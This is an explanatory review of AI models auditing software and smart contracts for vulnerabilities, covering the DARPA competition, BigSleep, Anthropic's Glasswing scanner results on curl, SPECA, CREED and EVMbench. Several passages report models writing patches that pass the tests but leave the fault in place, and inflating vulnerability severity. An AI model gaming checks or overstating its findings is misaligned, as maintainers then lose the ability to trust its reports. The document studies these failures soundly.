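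Comparing the teams' systems with conventional fuzzing alone gives a better estimate of how much the language models contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that the systems triggered 22 planted flaws that parallel fuzzing could not. Out of DARPA's total of 54, that leaves about 32 that fuzzing could also trigger. Zhang and colleagues credit the 22 mainly to language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways and most teams did better than fuzzing alone. Nobody reran the systems without the models, so their contribution has not been measured directly.

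Many of the 22 bugs required inputs that random changes almost never produce. A program may accept only a correctly structured PDF with a form inside it, or decompress its input before reaching the faulty line. A fuzzer that flips a few bytes of compressed data usually breaks the file. A language model can read the code that handles the format and write a short script that produces a valid file.

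This is fairly direct evidence that models can follow what code literally does. Working out which input leads to a bad state is the same backwards task that CWM did poorly on, and here the answer was checked by running the code. A plausible but mistaken account of the code would not have produced the crash. But a system could try many inputs and needed only one to work, so the result doesn't show that any single reading of the code was reliable. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was also examining a recent change, which greatly narrowed the search.

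The models struggled with exact calculation. Neither the systems nor plain fuzzing triggered two flaws in curl, a data-transfer tool. The inputs needed to trigger them had to pass through operations such as encryption, and the models kept getting these transformations wrong. Simulated execution has the same weakness with heavy arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a tool do the calculation.

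The competition also provides little evidence about training. Two teams fine-tuned open models, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final, to help gather relevant code for its patching agents. The other successes came from general models with tools and instructions. The organisers did not test whether misleading names or comments would cause the systems to make errors. A few of the planted flaws even contained the word "flag", which revealed what a patch should delete.

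### After the competition

The finalists' systems are now open source, but they were hard to reuse because their builders designed them for large cloud clusters. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes software for running such systems on ordinary open-source projects and combining several of them. It reports that language models achieved more in the competition alongside fuzzing and program analysis than they did alone.

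FuzzingBrain has continued to look for bugs in real software. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a two-week run on 58 libraries used by Google's Chrome browser, which produced 472 harnesses and 30 reported vulnerabilities, 16 of them confirmed so far. In *Finding Bugs Isn't Enough* (Leano, 2026), Theori's security product team cites its results at a later contest, Wiz's ZeroDay Cloud in 2025, though a company's account of its own success is weak evidence. No later contest appears to have produced an analysis as detailed as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

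The most useful recent comparison comes from Google's daily work on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Fuzzilli, a specialised fuzzer, with BigSleep, an AI agent that reviews new code and writes test cases to confirm suspected bugs. The table shows their results from April to September 2026.

| What is counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
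| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

The lead switches twice between rows. BigSleep had the larger total, but it included many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli reported more vulnerabilities, but many were duplicates, because one fault can crash a program in slightly different places and look like several. The last row is the fairest comparison, and it shows the two tools roughly level.

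Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. That method tends to undercount the overlap, since a bug that one tool reports first may be fixed before the other finds it. Groß therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and found an overlap of about 60%. On either estimate, each approach found many vulnerabilities that the other would have missed. Groß did not compare costs, because nobody had tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

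The 2026 result is more favourable to language models than the competition's was. Experts have fuzzed V8 for years, yet BigSleep still found new vulnerabilities in it at about the same rate as a purpose-built fuzzer. BigSleep reads the code, predicts a fault and then has to demonstrate it, so its method is also well suited to auditing code by what it does.

### Faults that a crash doesn't reveal

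Checking for a crash is a much better way to confirm that a flaw exists than to confirm that it was fixed properly. Zhang and colleagues ran two general patching agents on the competition's planted flaws and reviewed the patches by hand. Twenty of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other passed every automatic check but were wrong.

Some patches only stopped the crash. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might limit the number of passes without fixing the cause. Others changed the program's intended behaviour. One patch to an image library removed the memory error but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, which neither the sanitizer nor the project's tests checked. The finalists' own systems also made such mistakes, but less often.

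Newer models have the same problem on difficult cases. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Few repairs met that standard, and models often added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six hard cases can't establish how often ordinary patches fail, but they show that passing the tests doesn't prove a vulnerability is fixed.

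The absence of a crash is also poor evidence that code is sound. The competition included 13 warnings from static analysers, 8 of them valid and 5 false. Three teams relied mainly on matching a warning to an input that triggered the flaw. This could confirm a valid warning but not rule out a false one, since failing to cause a crash might only mean they hadn't tried the right input. Two teams that used a language model to judge the warnings got 10 and 9 of the 13 right, compared with the 8 they would have got by calling every warning valid.

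Sanitizers can detect more than memory errors. The Java challenges included flaws that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder or run unauthorised commands, and special checks can flag these actions when they happen. Each check works because someone has written a rule that applies to almost every program. No such rule specifies which customers should get a discount, or that 1900 was not a leap year.

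Programmers call these logic bugs. Park and Yun (2026) note in *Agentic Fuzzing* that they are hard for fuzzers to find because triggering one often produces no distinctive signal. They instead give an AI agent a past bug and have it work out the cause, then look for similar mistakes elsewhere. The past bug gives the agent an example of the kind of behaviour developers have already agreed is wrong.

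Models can find some logic bugs with less elaborate help. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using models to find such bugs and found that the simplest worked best. The tests found previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler, according to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026). Running the software can show that it behaves as the model predicted, but someone still has to establish which rule that behavior breaks.

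## Can an auditor tell a fault from a feature without knowing the intent?

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, the data-transfer tool. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, at low severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts the other four as three false positives and one ordinary bug. The three false positives described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The model seems to have understood what the code did in these cases but treated known behaviour as a fault. Reading the documentation, rather than reading the code more carefully, would have helped it avoid this mistake.

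### Forty-five reports about curl

Curl's maintainers, the people who look after its code, later signed up for a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. As Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains, projects that enrol receive the model's reports without any human review. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what happened when 45 reports of vulnerabilities arrived at once in November. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

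| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, always of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Backwards | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 91% (41 of 45 cases) for finding something wrong with the code, but 11% (5 of 45) for finding vulnerabilities. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

Whether an attacker could use a bug in curl to cause harm depends on how people run curl, which inputs a stranger can control, and which harms the project has committed to preventing. Security specialists call a description of these a threat model. Little of this information is in the faulty function, so an auditor can describe the function perfectly and still misjudge whether the bug is a security risk.

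The 11% also partly reflects curl's policy. The project had begun to raise its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, and now treats more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. This makes the figure hard to compare with older ones, such as the 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 that turned out to be ordinary bugs. It also means that a policy change can alter the right verdict on unchanged code.

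The backwards report was a worse kind of mistake. In it, the model recommended replacing curl's correct approach with an inferior one, which would have introduced the vulnerability it was warning about. The model had noticed a difference that mattered for security but preferred the less secure approach.

### The same scanner on radare2

Radare2, a tool for taking programs apart to see how they work, enrolled in the same service. Its main maintainer, pancake, checked whether each reported bug was real and found no false positives among 372 reports. The scanner had also done well with curl on that question. Stenberg's figure was low because he asked whether the bugs were vulnerabilities.

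The radare2 reports included sanitizer crash logs and inputs that reproduced the faults, so in many cases the verdict did not depend on the program's purpose. That can't explain the whole result, because the batch also included authentication bypasses and logic faults. The scanner may also have had better guidance, since pancake had used another model to prepare its prompt and believes this led it to some obscure parts of the code.

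Knowing the program's purpose became necessary once the maintainer started on repairs. Anthropic had included suggested patches, but these often treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left similar bugs nearby. pancake thinks an input that triggers a fault proves that something is wrong, but choosing the right repair requires knowing how the code is supposed to work.

### What does a 94.2% true positive rate measure?

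A public dispute about Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, involves the same distinction. Partner organisations use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in important software, and Anthropic reports findings in open-source projects to their maintainers. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, a "true positive rate" of 94.2%.

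Garrity questions that rate in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and about 1,650 as duplicates, yet the claimed rate had risen from 90.8% since the ledger's launch. He suspects that Anthropic never updates the rate to reflect what it later learns about a finding.

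A withdrawn or duplicate finding isn't necessarily false, though. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. An entry may be withdrawn because the finding was retracted, because it repeats a known issue, or because it was replaced after someone edited its details. Duplicates could still distort the rate. If ten findings include four false ones and six reports of a single real bug, the rate is 60%, although only one of the five distinct claims is true. We can't tell from the published totals how large this effect is.

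KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, finds that VulnCheck quoted the numbers correctly but read some of them too harshly. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched, while the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the 94.2% covers only about 17% of the candidates. The reviewed findings may not be typical of the rest, since Anthropic prioritizes those it considers serious.

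Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if a maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the bug is real but falls outside the project's threat model. The firms also give their verdicts before the maintainers have seen the report. The 94.2% therefore mostly measures how often the models' findings were real faults, and it is close to the 91% from curl. It doesn't show that maintainers would call that share of the findings vulnerabilities, and Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact.

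Claude and the maintainers also judged severity differently. In September, Garrity compared the findings both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. KIberblick reports that Anthropic has acknowledged complaints about inflated ratings.

Anthropic's scanner leaves maintainers to judge whether each finding is a fault or a feature. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents the shortage of human reviewers as the main bottleneck. Leaving the judgment to maintainers is reasonable for projects that ask for unreviewed reports, but it still requires someone who knows the project.

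### Starting from a written standard

An auditor can get the missing knowledge from a specification. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) introduces SPECA, which turns a written standard into a list of properties and then checks programs against them.

They tried the method on Ethereum, a blockchain network whose participants run programs called clients. Separate teams write the clients in different programming languages, but all clients must follow the same published rules. A client that departs from the rules may disagree with the others about the state of the network, and in the worst case the network splits. Ethereum suits the method because its specification is public and authoritative.

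In the first half of the process, a language model collects the specification documents and uses words such as "must" and "should" to help pick out the rules. It then considers what an attacker might try and writes a list of security properties. These properties fall into four types, listed here with how often the findings from each proved correct in one part of the evaluation.

| Type of property | Meaning | Example | Correct findings |
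|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Always true | A participant stores at least the required amount of data | 18 of 24 |
| Precondition | True before an operation | Two lists have equal length before a check begins | 4 of 4 |
| Postcondition | True after an operation | A new set of data covers everything required | 1 of 2 |
| Trust assumption | Taken for granted by this component | Another component supplies valid data | 0 of 1 |

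In the second half, the model finds the code responsible for each property and breaks the property into smaller claims. It tries to argue from the code that every claim holds for all inputs and paths. If the argument fails, the gap becomes a possible finding, and the model looks for a plausible way to attack it. If the argument succeeds, the model rechecks its assumptions. A last review removes findings in unused code, attacks that only a trusted source could make, and anything outside the audit's scope. Kamba and colleagues call the argument a proof attempt, but it is written in words and no proof checker verifies it.

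### A list with duplicates

SPECA's most striking discovery was in a cryptographic library that several Ethereum clients share. The library uses commitments, short values that stand for larger pieces of data and let a client check the data against them. To check many pieces at once, it computes a number called a challenge from a list of commitments, in which the same commitment can appear more than once.

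Under the specification, the library should remove duplicates before it computes the challenge. For the list A, B, A, it should use A, B, but the code used A, B, A.

SPECA had derived the property that the challenge must come from the list without duplicates. It located the function that computes the challenge, but could not prove the property because the function received the original list. It then found that an attacker could choose duplicates to make the challenge differ from the one in the specification, so the library might accept an invalid proof. The developers have since fixed the fault.

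An auditor who only described the code could have correctly reported that duplicates affect the challenge, but that description would not show that this was a fault. The code contained one list with duplicates and one without. Both hold the same type of data and pass the code's type and length checks, but an attentive reader might have wondered why the function didn't use the list without duplicates.

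Nobody seems to have found this fault in time. The library was one of ten targets in a security contest that the company Sherlock ran in 2025. Professional auditors sent in 366 submissions, and none of the findings that the contest accepted mentioned the fault. The comparison with SPECA is uneven, because the auditors worked under time pressure, while SPECA's later run had a structured specification and a large computing budget.

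### How much did the specification help?

The contest judges accepted 15 vulnerabilities. In a new run after the contest, SPECA found 8 of them using properties it had generated itself. It found all 15 after experts added 7 properties by hand, mostly about cryptography and how the protocol's rules change over time.

The 8 is a better estimate of what the automatic system can do. The full 15 shows that the model can detect these faults when someone gives it the right property. It is weaker evidence of how often experts would think of that property, because the run took place after the contest, so the experts may have known which faults to look for.

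SPECA also found four bugs that were missing from the accepted findings, including the one with duplicates, and developers' fixes confirmed all four. Of its 72 findings after the final review, 19 matched vulnerabilities from the contest, sometimes with several findings matching the same one, and 24 were false. The other 29 were minor problems, bugs that developers had fixed separately, or plausible concerns that nobody had confirmed.

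A third of the reports were therefore false positives, compared with 88% in the researchers' earlier approach, which simply asked a model to find bugs. They attribute the improvement to making the model commit to a definite claim and test it. The comparison is rough because the 88% came from preliminary experiments with a prototype. Still, even before the final review removed any reports, only 43% of those from the proof attempts were false positives.

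Kamba and colleagues traced 16 of the false positives to their causes. Eight came from misunderstanding which components trusted each other, two from misreading the specification, and six from misreading the code. So in 10 of the 16 cases, the model was wrong about what the code was supposed to do or guard against. The sample is small, but it suggests that reading the code more accurately would have prevented fewer than half of these errors.

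They also argue that none of the 15 vulnerabilities could have been inferred from the code alone. This was their own judgement, made after the fact, and it seems inconsistent with the paper's introduction, which describes all 15 as recognisable local defects in the code. Some of their examples are persuasive, though. One client correctly used the original algorithm to choose which participant proposes the next block of transactions, but a newer specification had replaced that algorithm. An auditor without the new specification would have seen working code.

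With a shared list of properties, an auditor can also compare programs. One property required clients to take certain settings from the official schedule whenever the network's rules changed. Three clients used local defaults and failed the check, while a fourth read the schedule and passed.

### Inferring what the developer assumed

Most software has nothing like Ethereum's specification, but an auditor can still look for signs of intent in the code itself. If a programmer checks that a value exists before using it, they presumably believed it might be missing. If another line uses the same value without a check, one of the two lines is probably wrong. In 2001, Engler and colleagues used such contradictions to find bugs, with hand-written patterns.

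In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) use a language model to list what a function does, infer what the developer believed when writing it, judge whether each belief is reasonable, and work out when it would fail. They call this method CREED. The table shows two of their examples.

| Step | A sign-in function | A function that cancels payments |
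|---|---|---|
| What it does | Gives the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password | Checks only the user's site and whether the payment is pending |
| Inferred belief | Outsiders can't tell the two errors apart | Anyone from the same site may cancel the payment |
| Reasonable? | Yes | No |
| How it fails | The two cases take different lengths of time | A user cancels somebody else's payment |

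In the sign-in function, the developer's aim was sound, but the code did not achieve it because response times could still reveal whether an account existed. An auditor can infer that aim from the identical error messages, since there would be little reason to make them identical unless the developer wanted to hide something. Without that inference, the auditor would have no reason to call the timing difference a fault. In the payment function, the inferred belief was itself wrong, so careful coding could not have made the function safe.

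Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 functions, each with a vulnerability that became public between September 2025 and March 2026. They chose recent cases so the model would be unlikely to know them from training. Each method used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could list several findings. A finding counted as a hit only if it explained the cause of the known vulnerability and the conditions for it.

| Method | Vulnerabilities explained | Explained only in the faulty version | Findings per hit |
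|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 39 of 50 | 33 | 7.9 |
| Model reasons before answering | 34 | 26 | 11.3 |
| Step-by-step security prompt | 27 | 27 | 5.2 |
| Several agents debate the findings | 21 | 20 | 3.3 |

The middle column is a version of the paired test. CREED's 33 out of 50 is not comparable to the paired scores of most vulnerability detectors, which are much lower, because CREED made about six findings per function and needed only one of them to match. Other findings about the repaired function did not count against it.

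A reader would have had to go through about eight of CREED's findings for every known vulnerability, but many of the rest were not mistakes. When Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function by hand, 37 of 50 described a real vulnerability (74% precision). Of those 37, 23 described the known vulnerability and 14 described others, 11 of which developers had already patched. CREED's advantage depended on reading past the first finding. On first findings alone, it explained 23 of the known vulnerabilities, while the model that simply reasoned before answering explained 27.

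In ten of the 13 false first findings, CREED correctly identified when the function would fail, but code elsewhere in the program prevented that situation. CREED examined one function at a time, so it could not have detected that code. In the other three, it missed a safeguard inside the function. Misreading the code caused the smaller share of the false findings, as it did with SPECA.

Adding debating agents to filter CREED's reports lowered the number of findings per hit to 2.8, but the system then explained only 18 of the 50 vulnerabilities. The agents had discarded many real findings, which would be a serious problem for anyone who must not miss a vulnerability.

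### When a comment and the code disagree

Comments are more direct evidence of intent, and they can expose real mistakes, as they did in curl. *A new breed of analyzers*, an earlier post on Stenberg's blog, covers several hundred suspected bugs that researchers found with AI tools in 2025. In one case, an argument was optional according to the comment above the function, but the code would crash if a caller left it out.

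The tool had found a real contradiction between the comment and the code, but the mismatch alone was not enough to show which was wrong. The tool treated the code as the error, whereas the maintainers decided that the argument was required and corrected the comment. The mistake was still worth fixing, because a programmer who relied on the comment could have written a program that crashed.

The same habit can also lead a tool to report faults that don't exist, which the post warns can happen when comments are outdated. This differs from the bias that misleading names cause when a model describes code, because the model may understand both the code and the comment but wrongly treat the comment as what the developer currently wants.

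Other reports in the same batches were based on comparing curl with knowledge from outside the project. One tool flagged curl's code for Telnet, an old protocol for controlling remote computers, because it did not mark a special character as the protocol requires. Another report said that curl's code for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, did not check that data kept coming from the server that began the transfer, which is good practice. The project fixed both faults. Someone who knew only what the code did would have had no reason to object to either.

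The maintainers made about 50 fixes from a first list of more than 200 suspected problems. Some of the rest were false positives, but many were minor issues that the maintainers considered unimportant or disagreed with.

### The case for reading the code first

SPECA and CREED both use intent as evidence. SPECA writes down what the code should do before looking at the code, while CREED starts from what the code does and infers what the developer must have believed.

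The strongest argument for CREED's order comes from an experiment in which Liu and Böhme removed one step at a time. The full procedure explained 39 vulnerabilities. It explained 33 without the step that judged whether each belief was reasonable, 33 without the step that worked out how beliefs could fail, and only 30 without the first step, which lists what the code does. Listing what the code does was therefore the most useful step, even though the aim was to learn about the developer. The model saw the function's names throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether hiding them would help.

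Reading the code first also avoids limiting the search to problems that somebody has already thought of. Kamba and colleagues saw this limit when they tried SPECA on ordinary C and C++ projects. Claude Sonnet 4 found 18 apparent bugs beyond the known ones and reported 13 false positives, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 12 and reported 6. The researchers attribute this to the stronger model keeping more closely to the properties it was given, while the weaker one also examined nearby code and sometimes found real bugs there. Nobody outside the team has confirmed most of these extra bugs, and maintainers rejected two, so the pattern is only suggestive.

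For memory errors, a written specification may add little. On the same projects, the researchers compared SPECA with RepoAudit, an agent that searches code for a few kinds of memory fault without a specification. Each reached 88.9% precision in its best configuration, but RepoAudit cost about $24 and SPECA about $81. When both used DeepSeek R1, RepoAudit's precision was 87.2% and SPECA's 72.7%. Recall can't be compared fairly because the known bugs were ones RepoAudit had found earlier. Still, it makes sense that a specification helps little in recognising behaviour that no author wants.

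### The case for starting from the specification

An auditor who starts with the code has to decide which of its many behaviours to suspect. SPECA's early 88% false positive rate suggests how often a model can get this wrong when it has no definite claim to test. Documentation would also have ruled out the three false positives in curl's May report, and a library's usage rules can similarly show that a harness caused a crash. *Security Is Relative* also suggests that knowing the intended behaviour helps, because its agents did unusually well on pairs of faulty and repaired functions after first writing down how the code should behave.

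Some faults can only be recognised by checking the code against its current specification. The client with the outdated algorithm was consistent, ran normally and matched what its developers had once intended, so any beliefs an auditor inferred from it would have seemed reasonable. The code was wrong only because it didn't meet the current specification.

Experts wrote SPECA's seven extra properties once, and the system could apply them to all ten targets. An auditor who infers the developer's intent from each program has to repeat the work every time, and may infer a different intent for each.

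Neither team compared the two orders using the same model, code and documents. The table below is therefore an interpretation of separate results, and a direct comparison could change the entry for any kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors and other crashes | The code | Almost no program is meant to behave this way |
| Departure from a shared standard | The specification | The code may look sound and run normally |
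| A safeguard that doesn't achieve its aim | The code | The safeguard itself reveals what the developer wanted |
| A missing rule specific to one application | The application's own policy | General security practice does not include the rule |
| A comment that contradicts the code | Either | The auditor needs both, and someone must decide which is right |
| A mistake in the specification | The code | Checking against the specification would approve the mistake |

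The fourth row comes from one of CREED's failures. A file-sharing program let users with permission to share a file do so even when they weren't allowed to download it. The application's policy was that users who can't download a file shouldn't be able to share it. That policy seems sensible, but another program could reasonably separate the two permissions. Liu and Böhme conclude that further progress on such cases depends on giving the auditor the application's policy.

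### Specifications that are wrong or silent

SPECA treats the specification as correct and does not search it for flaws. This is a sensible limit for a tool that checks whether ten clients follow one specification. But if the specification contained a dangerous rule and every client followed it, all ten would pass. Comparing the clients with one another would not reveal the flaw either, because they would all follow the same rule.

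The leap-year function has the same problem when its documentation also leaves out the century rule. An auditor who reads the code first might check its result for 1900 against the calendar, but one who takes the documentation as the final authority never will. Kamba and colleagues cite work by Cortier and others showing that even formal specifications can lack security properties that people would expect.

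A specification can also be unclear. SPECA produced two false positives by misreading ambiguous passages in the standard, which the protocol's developers understood differently. Its final review caught neither, since its three checks concern unused code, trusted sources and scope. The correct reading of these passages depended on the developers' shared understanding, which the standard did not record.

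When a specification doesn't cover a behavior, an auditing model has to rely on general good practice. This worked for the payment function, because hardly any business wants customers to cancel each other's payments, but it failed for the file-sharing program. The model can't always tell these situations apart, since in both it finds no written rule and supplies one that seems reasonable.

Documented shortcomings are even harder to classify. Curl's maintainers rejected three of Mythos's findings because the documentation already covered the behaviour. That was a legitimate decision about their own project, and it meant they didn't have to treat an accepted limitation as a new discovery. But a documented limitation can still harm a user who never reads the documentation. An auditor who starts from the code will keep reporting such cases, while one who starts from the documentation will tend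 to pass over them. The better starting point depends on whether the maintainers want to reconsider old decisions or only learn about new mistakes.

Curl has since begun publishing minor reports as soon as they arrive, marked as awaiting assessment, and Stenberg invites anyone to comment on them before the maintainers decide.

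## How well do models audit contracts, where the text itself is binding?

Curl's maintainers can decide what their program is supposed to do and correct it in the next release. A smart contract's developer usually has less control. The contract has a fixed address on a blockchain, and people use it by sending transactions that name one of its functions. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that every computer that processes the transaction computes the same result. If the code pays out, the money moves without anyone reviewing the request first.

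In *Shuttle*, Xue, She and colleagues (2026) give an example of a contract that holds pooled savings. Depositors own shares in the pool, and a withdrawal should cost them a matching number of shares. Suppose 10 shares represent 100 coins. Withdrawing 1 coin should cost 0.1 of a share, but the contract works in whole numbers and rounds this down to 0, so it pays out the coin without taking any shares. The computer follows the contract as written, even though no author would want this result.

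### The DAO

The best-known dispute over such a text concerns The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In 2016, investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's published terms gave its code precedence over any description of the code. That June, someone moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a separate fund they controlled. They could do this because the contract paid out money before updating its record of what the recipient was owed.

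Some people argued that this was not theft, because the terms made the code the agreement and the code allowed the withdrawal. An open letter from someone claiming to be the attacker made the same argument. An auditor who accepted it could never report a fault, because they would have nothing to check the code against except the code itself.

Others thought that the investors had agreed to the fund as its creators described it, and that the code was a faulty attempt to write that agreement down. Most of the Ethereum community took this side, and in July 2016 they adopted a change to the network's software, known as a fork, that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. A minority rejected the change and continued the original blockchain as Ethereum Classic.

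The fork overrode the result without changing what The DAO's code did. It was possible partly because the fund's own rules stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. Most victims have no such delay, and Peng and colleagues note that losses from smart contracts are often instant and irreversible. So an auditor needs to find the flaw before the contract goes live.

### EVMbench

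In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests AI agents on serious flaws from 40 audits. Most of the flaws come from public contests among independent auditors. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three modes, and Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the number of flaws in each mode and the best scores at launch.

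| Mode | What the agent does | How the benchmark scores it | Flaws | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Audits a project and writes a report | Another model checks the report for each known flaw | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Patch | Repairs the contract | The original tests must pass and the attack must fail | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | Attacks the contract on an isolated test blockchain | A program checks whether the money moved | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

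OpenAI's EVMbench page now lists 117 flaws and an exploitation score of 71.0%. At launch, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported 120 flaws, and The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* reported a score of 72.2%. OpenAI seems to have revised the page after the launch, but the page doesn't explain the change. Later evaluations have continued to use the original 120 flaws.

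An agent trying to exploit a contract can tell whether it has succeeded. If no money moved, it can try again. An agent trying to detect flaws gets no such signal, and OpenAI found that these agents sometimes stopped after reporting one problem instead of auditing the whole project. In detect mode, agents also get credit only for flaws that human auditors had already found, so they get none for finding a real flaw that the auditors missed.

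But the 72.2% and 45.6% scores cover different sets of flaws. The exploit mode uses a subset for which the designers could stage an attack and check the result automatically, and those flaws may also have been easier to find.

An experiment with hints gives better evidence that finding the flaw was the harder part, because it kept the tasks the same. The Decoder reports that telling agents where to look raised successful exploits from 63% to 96% and successful repairs from 39% to 94%, so most of the failed repairs came from not finding the flaw.

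### Errors in the answer key

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells contract audits, reviewed some of EVMbench's entries and concluded that at least four of the flaws listed as high-severity could not be exploited. All four came from code for Tempo, a new blockchain for payments.

One entry in the answer key was based on the assumption that subtracting too much from a balance would make it wrap around to an enormous number, as it did in older versions of Solidity, the language of most Ethereum contracts. In the version this contract uses, such a subtraction cancels the whole transaction, so the entry was wrong about what the code does. An agent that read the contract correctly would have lost a point for not reporting the flaw.

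Removing four entries out of 120 would move a score of 45.6% by less than two percentage points. That could reorder closely ranked models but not change the overall result. OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the set, though, so there may be more errors.

The company's other objection was that most of the flaws come from audit reports published in 2024 and 2025, which the models had probably seen in training. Paradigm's Yukseloglu (2026) says in *EVMbench* that the benchmark also includes tasks from unreleased contracts. The Tempo entries best answer this objection, but they are also where OpenZeppelin found the errors.

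### Attacks that happened after training

Peng and colleagues tested 26 combinations of models and agent software on the original 120 flaws. The best, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.5%. They then collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, when all the models had been released or were about to be. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 (65%) of the 20 cases with a usable result.

Memorised audit reports can't explain that 65%, but that score doesn't prove that the original scores were free of memorisation. Each new case had only one flaw to find, which a real attacker had already exploited. Among the other models, GLM-5's score rose from 20.8% to 42.9%, while the score of one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 37.5% to 30.0%. With so few cases and mostly single runs, these shifts are weak evidence about any one model.

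The results for exploitation were much clearer. Five agents each attacked all 22 contracts in an isolated copy of the blockchain, with six hours per contract, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. On EVMbench's own exploit tasks, the best agent in the same study scored 61.1%.

Peng and colleagues say this contradicts the conclusion that finding flaws is the main obstacle. It does show that the conclusion doesn't hold everywhere, but the zero reflects a harder task as well as harder contracts. In the new test, agents had to work out how the contract interacted with others on a live network and finish with more money than they started with.

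The flaws that agents missed help show how well they read code literally. Agents reliably caught familiar problems, such as a missing permission check, but in one project all 26 combinations missed a flaw that depended on whether the code rounded a number down or up.

Xue and colleagues describe four ways an auditing system can miss the rounding flaw in the savings contract. It may never look at the related functions together, or never suspect the rounding. It may notice the problem but pass it to the next step as a vague note about "precision loss", or dismiss it because rounding down is supposed to favour the pool. Rounding down does favour the pool on deposits, because the contract hands out fewer shares, but it hurts the pool on withdrawals, because the contract collects fewer. Working through one withdrawal with numbers would reveal the mistake.

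### Newer models and a live contest

Detection scores have risen since the launch. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the 120 flaws, with and without access to 83 "skills", which are folders of written guidance such as checklists and examples of past flaws.

| Model | Flaws found | With skills available | Reports matching a known flaw | With skills available |
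|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 80.8% | 28.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% | 53.3% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.2% | 41.7% | 27.6% | 26.5% |

GPT-5.5 opened at least one skill in every audit, and its improvement suggests that a strong model still benefits from being told what tends to go wrong in contracts. Opus 4.8 never opened any skills, so its small gain can't have come from reading them. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Pro also barely used them, and its scores fell slightly.

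The last two columns resemble precision but understate it, because some of the unmatched reports may describe real flaws that the human auditors missed. A developer would still have to read about three of GPT-5.5's reports, or five of Opus 4.8's, to find one known flaw. The newer models are also more likely to have been trained on the audit reports, and perhaps on the benchmark.

A live contest avoids that problem because nobody has published the answers yet. Xue and colleagues, several of whom work for the security company CertiK, entered their auditing system in a public contest that ended in November 2026 and had 896 participants. The system found 34 of the 72 flaws that the organisers rated high or medium, including 6 of the 8 rated high, and finished third. The organisers accepted 78 of its 84 submissions.

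That 93% acceptance rate is far above the match rates in the table, but before submitting its findings, the team removed duplicates and anything outside the contest's rules, and checked the findings with working demonstrations. The paper doesn't name the contest, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

The system's design is also relevant to literal auditing. The system first extracts the contract's intended behavior from the documentation and matches it to the functions. Near the end, it tests each suspected flaw by substituting concrete values into the code.

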